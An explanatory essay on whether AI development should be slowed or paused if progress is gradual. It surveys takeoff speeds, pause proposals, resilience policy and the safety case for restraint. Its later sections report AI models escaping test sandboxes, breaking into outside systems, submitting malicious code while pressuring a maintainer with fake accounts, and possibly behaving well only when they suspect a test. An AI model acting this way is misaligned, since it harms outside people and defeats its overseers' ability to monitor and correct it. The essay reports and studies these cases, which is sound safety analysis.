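# Whether to slow or prevent AI development if progress is gradual

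## What gradual progress means and what restraint would involve

Since late 2022, researchers, lawmakers and AI company staff have argued over whether to slow, pause or prohibit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Much of the case for doing so rests on the possibility of sudden progress. If an AI system could go from modest ability to overwhelming power within days, nobody would have time to notice and correct a mistake, so people would have to take every precaution beforehand. Many researchers instead expect AI to improve in many small steps, with weaker systems in use before stronger ones exist. If they are right, is there still a reason to slow AI development, or to prevent some of it?

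### Three meanings of "gradual"

People who call AI progress gradual may mean that capability grows without sudden jumps, that it takes a long time to grow, perhaps decades, or that diffusion is gradual, with the technology spreading bit by bit through firms, institutions and daily life after it is invented. Only the first is gradual progress in the strict sense. Either of the first two claims can be true without the other, because capability can grow quickly without jumps or slowly with them.

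Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend), proposed a test based on economic growth instead. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

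"Slow" is a strange word for a four-year doubling of output, which requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case in which AI can do any work that people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. AI output triples every year, while human output stays fixed at 1. The arithmetic is as follows.

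| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling, so this case just passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. AI's output grows without any sudden jump, yet it goes from about a hundredth of human output to equalling it in four years. In the first year it adds only 2% to total output, which few people would notice. The model assumes that AI can replace people at everything, so it leaves out bottlenecks.

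Tom Davidson reached a similar picture by modelling compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate of about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. On Bostrom's scale, that would be a moderate takeoff. The essay compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but very steeply. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests that smooth progress may on average take less calendar time than progress with a jump in it. One possible reason is that useful early systems attract money and help to build their successors.

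Diffusion complicates Christiano's test, because world output depends on what people do with AI as well as on what AI can do. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore treat the speed of capability and the speed of impact as separate quantities. The gap between them was central to a 2021 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until then. He thought regulation and habit would keep weaker systems from transforming the economy, much as the time it takes to get a vaccine to patients has little to do with the time it takes to design one. On this view, slow diffusion is not evidence that capability is advancing slowly. In 2026, capability is advancing fast and adoption is slower.

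### Slowing, pausing, prohibiting and redirecting

Restraint means any deliberate limit on AI development. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described three kinds: slowing progress in general, for example by reducing funding; moving effort from riskier work to other work; and halting a category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety, which for some systems might mean halting it permanently. Later proposals make it useful to split the third kind in two.

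Slowing AI development means lowering the rate at which capability grows while work continues. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing that would last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. Pacing means controlling when systems above a given capability are created, and it need not stop anyone's work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, emphasized the standard rather than the delay when she described pacing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars.

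A pause is a temporary stop to some work. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them a cybersecurity test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks the month before.

A prohibition covers a whole category of systems and has no set end date. The example with the most public support is the October 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. But its signatories would lift the ban if there were scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

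Redirecting AI development changes what developers build but may not change the overall pace. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, for example, calls for AI that amplifies human abilities rather than AI that takes over more and more human roles.

All four concern development. A limit on use instead governs who may run a finished system and for what purpose. US officials relied on such limits in mid-2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Neither step stopped either company from training its next model, though limits on use can slow development indirectly by reducing the sales that help pay for it.

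Which kind of limit helps depends on where the harm arises. A rule about hiring software can protect job applicants without restricting research. But it would not have helped in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Why ask, when AI is advancing fast?

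Gradual progress is worth considering even while AI capability is growing quickly, because fast progress can still come in small steps, and some experts expect it to slow or to matter less than AI developers hope. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "replacement" camp expects slower progress than the others and thinks AI will take over some or most human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. If this camp is right, arguments for restraint that assume an explosion of capability fail, though others may still hold.

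Some people who fear that AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment picture one system suddenly seizing power, while others picture humans ceding control bit by bit as AI replaces them in economic, political and social roles. That gradual loss of control could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and it could take decades.

Some people see gradual progress as the aim of restraint. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that developers may have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. Anthropic gave a similar reason in June 2026 for wanting the world to have the option of a slowdown, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). If they are right, gradual progress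 is a poor argument against restraint, because restraint may be what makes progress gradual.

A slowdown might also make progress both slower and less gradual. One objection Grace collected is that fast work now keeps progress smooth, and that smoothness matters more than extra years. The worry is that a limit could create an overhang of unused potential, such as stockpiled chips, which could cause a jump in capability when the limit ends.

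### The debate from 2022 to 2026

In a December 2022 essay, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, criticized a double standard among people who feared extinction from AI. They had spent some fifteen years on the hugely ambitious task of designing a safe superintelligence, she wrote, but dismissed slowing AI down because it would take too much coordination. She had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, but she argued that restraint is ordinary, since societies have held back nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and a good deal of medical research out of concern for safety or ethics.

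The idea reached a wide public three months later through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people signed. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, under which systems would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

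"Pause Giant AI Experiments" warned of an "out-of-control race", but it also raised two questions that would apply even if progress were gradual. It asked whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether they should build minds that might one day replace us.

The proposed pause was narrower than many readers assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that general research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The pause might apply only to training runs above a certain amount of compute, which the institute considered a good proxy for a system's power. The institute conceded that the governance it wanted would take longer to establish than the six months the pause would last. It hoped the pause would get competing companies talking, as a voluntary halt to some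 genetic experiments had done for biologists before their 1975 conference at Asilomar.

No lab paused, and the letter's other effects are harder to determine. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) points to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. All of these came after the letter, but GPT-4 had appeared only a week before it and would have drawn attention anyway. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) notes that by September Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was talking about "slowing down" AI rather than pausing it, and saw a British summit on AI safety as the best way to do so.

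The next large appeal, in October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions were met, instead of a fixed-term limit on training above a threshold. In July 2026, 1,386 of the companies' own staff signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), which asks the US to support building the international tools that would make a slowdown possible, but does not ask for a slowdown now. Their main fear was automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI systems and could speed up that work beyond anyone's control. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had urged this in an essay. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found policymakers still divided about what to do.

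### Where the positions part

Most of the disagreement is about five points, and people who agree on how fast AI is likely to progress can still disagree on all five.

Gradual progress gives institutions time to react, but that time helps only if they use it. Christiano expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already disrupted and alarmed. Yudkowsky replied that Covid came in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators still moved slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had their own supply.

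Gradual progress may still give little warning of harm. Yudkowsky granted that every dangerous system will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but that predecessor may not look dangerous. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, the pile was close to critical but produced almost no power. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well and wait, so its operators would see nothing wrong. The incidents of summer 2026 are some evidence against his view, since people noticed them, Hugging Face contained the break-in, and two companies paused some training. However, the models involved were not holding back to avoid notice.

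Whether people can undo the harm also matters. A city can withdraw a faulty benefits system and pay compensation, but if AI systems more capable than any human held real power, people might have no way to take that power back. Anyone who thinks this could happen has a reason for caution that does not weaken when progress slows, though most members of the replacement camp do not think it could.

People have long disagreed about whether anyone can choose the direction of a technology. Grace thinks the economic forces are weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of people a year. Pacing the Frontier describes a different situation, in which every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down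 alone. Nobody was racing to develop penicillin in the 1930s, so its history is a weak guide to what AI companies would do.

Delay can also do harm. Grace's list of precedents includes a US ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A. The bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A long delay to AI could likewise lead to the deaths of people it would have helped to cure, and some of her opponents add that advanced AI would reduce other risks of extinction. Gradual progress makes the harm from delay easier to estimate, because each generation of systems gives some idea of how useful the next would be.

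## The case for adapting instead of restraining

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025) that society should adapt to AI instead of trying to hold it back. They called AI "normal" because they considered it a tool people can keep control of, and expected its effects to arrive at the pace at which people and organisations change. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also applied it to electricity and the internet.

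Gradual progress here means gradual diffusion of AI through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but they think large economic effects would still take decades even if someone could speed up research on methods without limit. The fast growth of capability in 2026 therefore does not refute their argument as long as adoption remains slow.

### Where the speed limits lie

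"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into three stages, each with its own limits on speed. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion is the spread of those products into wider use.

Invention can slow when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, or when chips or money run short. These are the weakest limits, and the argument does not depend on them. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

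Innovation is slower wherever an AI system has to learn from situations in which mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed developers to collect more realistic data, but this took over two decades because developers could safely expand testing only a little each round. Companies also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry.

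Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) measures the gap between a capable model and a useful product. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent that scores 70% might do the same 70% of its tasks correctly every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A business could give the first agent the tasks it does well, but someone would have to check everything the second one did.

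AI spreads most slowly where errors do the most harm. Epic, a health-records company, built a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its own tests. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had made. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to wait before adopting AI tools.

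Even safe and useful technologies can take decades to produce large gains. When electricity arrived, factory owners swapped their steam engines for electric generators and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan thinks AI will need the same kind of reorganisation, which has hardly begun even in software engineering.

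Electricity may be the wrong comparison. The writer oliviahelens points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that search engines, social media and smartphones spread within years. People can likewise start using AI without buying new machinery. But a company that gives its staff a chatbot has not yet reorganised its work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that reorganisation to take decades.

### How people could stay in control

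Slow diffusion would be little comfort if AI systems eventually escaped human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep increasing indefinitely, so they propose to keep AI safe by limiting its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. For instance, a very capable system might have no authority to spend money. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on making sure it would use power well.

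Engineers already have many ways to limit what an AI system can do. They can give an agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and add a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a set threshold. Auditors can test it before release, and simpler, more reliable systems can monitor it afterwards. These measures don't require a person to approve every action, a requirement that would remove most of the benefit of automation.

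Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such controls, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went differently, partly because a social harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than a crash is to a car. Where the market fails, they want ordinary regulation of how people use AI. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, and he wants policy to prevent it.

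This confidence rests partly on the belief that people working with AI will remain at least as capable as AI on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can far outperform people at relatively few tasks like chess, where speed matters so much. But oliviahelens replies that speed does not explain AI's success at predicting the structure of proteins, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Even in chess, human partners stopped adding anything to the best programs around 2013. If that happens in more fields, people could still set limits on AI systems but would find it harder to judge the systems' work.

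A second weakness is that a system can do harm before any customer adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would soon be sent back to its designers. But the Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment, so caution among customers could not have prevented it. Narayanan also expects the whole framework to hold "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems improving themselves.

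### One barrier or many

Governments have to act without knowing whether AI is a normal technology, and some policies that would help if it is would do harm if it isn't, or the reverse. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is normal, the restriction would mainly concentrate wealth and power. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think estimates of the probability of catastrophe can settle the matter, because there are no similar past events to base them on. They prefer policies that would be useful, or at least harmless, even if their own view of AI were wrong.

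This leads them to favour resilience over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They object that the knowledge to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Concentrating AI in a few models also creates shared weaknesses. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could similarly affect every product built on it.

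Their programme for resilience has four parts:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research, transparency rules and technical expertise in government
- preparing specific defences, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI capabilities and oversight widely, through competition, open models and multiple regulators

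Someone who wants a pause could support the first three parts. Only the last conflicts with restraint, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

### A cyberattack under each policy

Suppose a criminal uses AI to steal from a large company. A model gathers personal details about the staff from social media, picks likely targets and writes each a convincing email. The criminal then uses the passwords the targets give away to enter the company's accounts.

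Under nonproliferation, the government tries to keep capable models away from criminals and requires developers to make their models refuse harmful requests. Refusal works badly here because each request looks innocent. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Denying access works better while it lasts. But if someone steals a model's weights, or a foreign company publishes an equivalent model, every company that relied on the restriction loses its protection at once.

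A resilience approach plans for the possibility that a criminal may already have an AI model that can write phishing emails. Each email still has to get past a spam filter and a trained employee. If it does, the browser may block the fake login page, and the operating system may block unauthorised access. These defences work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

Layered defences can still stop most attacks when one layer fails. If four defences each let through a fifth of attacks and fail independently, 16 in 10,000 attacks get past all four (0.2⁴). If one defence stops working altogether, 80 get through. If a single barrier that normally lets through 16 in 10,000 stops working, all 10,000 get through. However, the layers may not fail independently. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might defeat the browser and the operating system together.

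For attacks on software itself, Narayanan and Kapoor point to a precedent. Security researchers have long had automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download many of them for free. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems, so software became safer, although for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

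The latest AI models are a harder test of adaptation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports an experiment on a simulated network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards turned off, both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had failed every time. A company could use the same models to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does. That helps only if the company gets access to the models first and has staff who can fix the weaknesses.

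### The time before a capability spreads

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, addresses how much time defenders have. Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists and criminals do enormous damage and that society is not ready for it. But she thinks trying to deny them access indefinitely is a mistake, because although training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, reproducing any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

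She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would have to watch only large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes cheap and widely available. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, pay for defensive tools built with the newest models, and plan how to recover from a large attack. They could also prepare for biological weapons by requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and antivirals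 that work against many pathogens. She offers these as examples and stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

Better forecasts and tests of dangerous abilities can lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start earlier. Keeping the newest models private for some months can also lengthen it by delaying attackers. Toner supports such delays, so she objects to nonproliferation mainly as a permanent strategy.

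For cyberattacks, the buffer is now short. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months in its earlier measurements. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for a newer model, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a model whose weights came out in November matched one Anthropic released in June. These figures show how soon well-equipped attackers can use an open model, and someone with only a home computer may have to wait longer.

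Slowing frontier development would delay both the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its later spread, so it would not necessarily lengthen the adaptation buffer between them. But it could reduce the number of new threats that defenders face at once. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

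Her distinction between the frontier and a fixed level of capability helps with a dispute about enforcement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes global nonproliferation of certain very advanced capabilities as complicated but not impossible, given American dominance of AI infrastructure. Both can be right, because export controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement but could limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands used to train a frontier model.

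### Harms that need no wide adoption

If defences spread as slowly as other uses of AI, a buffer of a few months is far too short. A policy briefing by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes the normal-technology view of cyber risk, in which defensive systems spread over the next couple of decades. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be especially important "in the coming months". A criminal group only has to download a model, but a hospital that wants better defences has to find money, replace old systems and train staff.

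In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the normal-technology view fitted the economic evidence so far, but he doubted that it applied to the risks. In their reply, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say he worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and abilities that surprise even AI developers, and thought these could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

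They conceded that attackers do not have to go through slow organisational adoption. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on a separate claim, that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do if society invests in resilience. Even if slow diffusion gives workers decades to adjust, a power company may have only a few months to protect its network from attackers.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for their view. oliviahelens argues that the slowness of institutions is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, since an engineered pathogen could cause a catastrophe without wide adoption of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can make several of these harder to obtain. This is a reason to screen DNA orders whatever happens with AI. It is less reassuring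 about a skilled group or a hostile state, which may already have the equipment and lack only the knowledge. Even so, oliviahelens grants that the policy of resilience may be sound despite her criticism.

Resilience can also help determine when to release a model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model can be acceptably safe in one society and too dangerous in another, depending on how much harm each can absorb at the time. By that standard, weak defences are a reason to delay a release until they improve.

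### Whether governments can build the defences

Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to share information, and thousands of schools, hospitals and local governments to act on it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not good at this. When they wrote, it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still called resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk.

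Cybersecurity was weak long before AI. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, says in *America's Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software* (The Long Game, 2026) that the underlying problem is poor software, which companies have sold for decades because they were not rewarded for making it secure. If she is right, AI tools for finding flaws will help less than they could until governments or customers change those incentives. Competition between countries might partly motivate that change. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse, so resilience is part of competing well.

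Restraint also needs capable governments, especially if it depends on agreements between countries. But some restrictions are easier to start. A president can order a few companies to withhold a model without waiting for Congress, and the companies bear most of the immediate burden. Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains much of the appeal of such measures. They want strong justification for any policy that restricts people before harm has occurred, puts the burden on companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. But they don't reject every limit. They consider export controls on chips modest, and they think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

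They also warn that neglecting resilience now could lead to harsher and less effective controls later. If nonproliferation were the main defence, one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be worse because nobody had prepared. The limits US officials put on access to new models in mid-2026 are consistent with this warning, though the limits might have been needed even with better defences.

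## The safety case for restraint when progress is gradual

Better defences help against criminals who misuse AI, but they may do much less against an AI system that its own developers cannot control. Toner excluded that danger from her argument for adaptation. People who worry about it compare how fast AI becomes more capable with how fast researchers learn to make it safe. Even if capability grows in small steps, the steps can come faster than researchers can do the safety work each one needs.

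### Three factors in safe development

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith names three factors that determine whether people can develop advanced AI safely. He works at Anthropic but expresses his own views in the paper.

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular step would be.
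- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

While safety progress keeps up with AI capabilities, developers can take the next step. If it falls behind, developers with good risk evaluation can tell that they should stop, but that helps only if they are able to. If risk evaluation falls behind as well, they no longer know which steps are safe and need extra time to find out.

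This argument does not require a sudden jump, because safety work can also fall behind gradual progress. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every four months, and each generation needs eight months of safety work before anyone can trust its successor. After two years, developers will have built six generations and done the safety work for three. If each generation brought the same improvement but took a year, they would finish each round of safety work with four months to spare.

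Carlsmith assumes that losing control of AI is a realistic danger, and he does not try to persuade people who think it silly. He also leaves aside most other harms, including those that could come from AI systems that do exactly what people ask. But he writes that if opponents accept that humanity would survive some scenarios only by slowing down, and still reject restraint, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

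Carlsmith argues more firmly for creating the ability to restrain AI, which he calls "building the brakes", than for restraining it immediately. He would also prefer to make developers meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before moving to the next, rather than impose a single long pause. He doubts that a complete halt could last for decades, because many groups might develop AI, governments change, and research on algorithms is hard to monitor. He therefore wants researchers to use the time gained by restraint for alignment work on real AI systems, and to have AI do much of that work if they can make it trustworthy enough. He disagrees with campaigners who would give up on technical safety research and work almost entirely on restraint.

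The rate of safety progress also affects how long a slowdown should last. By Carlsmith's rough estimate, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A year in which researchers learned nothing would therefore not be worthwhile, however dangerous AI was. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve the needed reduction each year for some years, though maybe not for decades.

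### Finding faults while they are small

If progress is gradual, developers may be able to do safety work without slowing down. Each new system resembles the one before it, so its faults should be similar. Faults appear in weaker systems first, when they can do only limited damage. Developers can then change the training or tighten controls, and check whether the next system behaves better. Continued development also gives researchers more advanced systems to study and to help with their research. During a halt, they would have to work with older systems, whose faults might be less relevant.

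Anthropic relies partly on this reasoning in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which gives experience with earlier models as one reason to think its newer ones are unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment across many situations. The other reasons include its alignment tests and what it knows about how it trained the models. However, the company says one limitation of its assessment is that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

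An incident involving Claude Mythos 5 gives the argument some support. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

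In response to its findings, AISI stopped enabling internet access by default and strengthened its sandboxes, the isolated environments that limit which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Later models also did better in Anthropic's tests. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the company tests for this kind of fault. Anthropic gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox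 in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released five months before Mythos 5.2.

This is good evidence that a developer can greatly reduce a fault while capability rises, but weaker evidence that the models now stay within the limits people set. In the Siren tests, recent Claude models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried measures that do not depend on better training: telling the model what the sandbox was for and what its rules were, having another system check actions before they ran, and giving the model a way to report weaknesses. In the best case, such measures cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by more than nine-tenths.

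Finding faults can take longer than building the next model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, until August. By then Mythos 5 had been on the market for about two months, so the case could not inform its release. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

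### Why the lessons may not carry over

Faults in weaker systems may be a poor guide to systems that could take control. Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it is "kind of cute" when an AI tries to escape in a laboratory with no chance of success. But he expects the same strange drives to be deadly in AI systems much smarter than people.

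A weak system may behave well because it has the aims its developers wanted, or because it has nothing to gain from behaving badly when people would quickly stop it. Its behaviour would be the same in either case until it became strong enough that people could not stop it. Even if capability rises smoothly, one of the small steps will be the first at which an attempt to take control would work. Yudkowsky's comparison with the first nuclear reactor therefore does not depend on a jump in capability.

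Models can also behave better without becoming less dangerous overall. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, agrees with Anthropic that the most aligned model so far can still be the one whose failures are most dangerous. A model that misbehaves a tenth as often may do more harm overall if each failure does a hundred times as much. He adds that a capable model has both the incentive and the ability to look aligned, so good test results are weaker evidence of alignment as models improve.

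Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, makes a similar point about the AI companies' own safety plans. In an interview with Tom Reed, he accepted that the plans could work, but noted that all the evidence for them comes from models still below human level in important respects.

No test on a weaker system can completely answer this objection. That is a strength, but it also lets someone who holds the objection dismiss any amount of good behaviour. However, researchers can already check some of the claims it rests on, such as whether models recognise tests, whether stronger models are harder to watch, and whether good behaviour learned in one setting appears in others.

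### Models that suspect a test

A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested can pass every test and still be dangerous. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation. Considering the possibility is different from believing it, and neither shows that the model would have acted differently if it had not suspected a test.

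Anthropic tried to measure something closer to an effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of its behaviour, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

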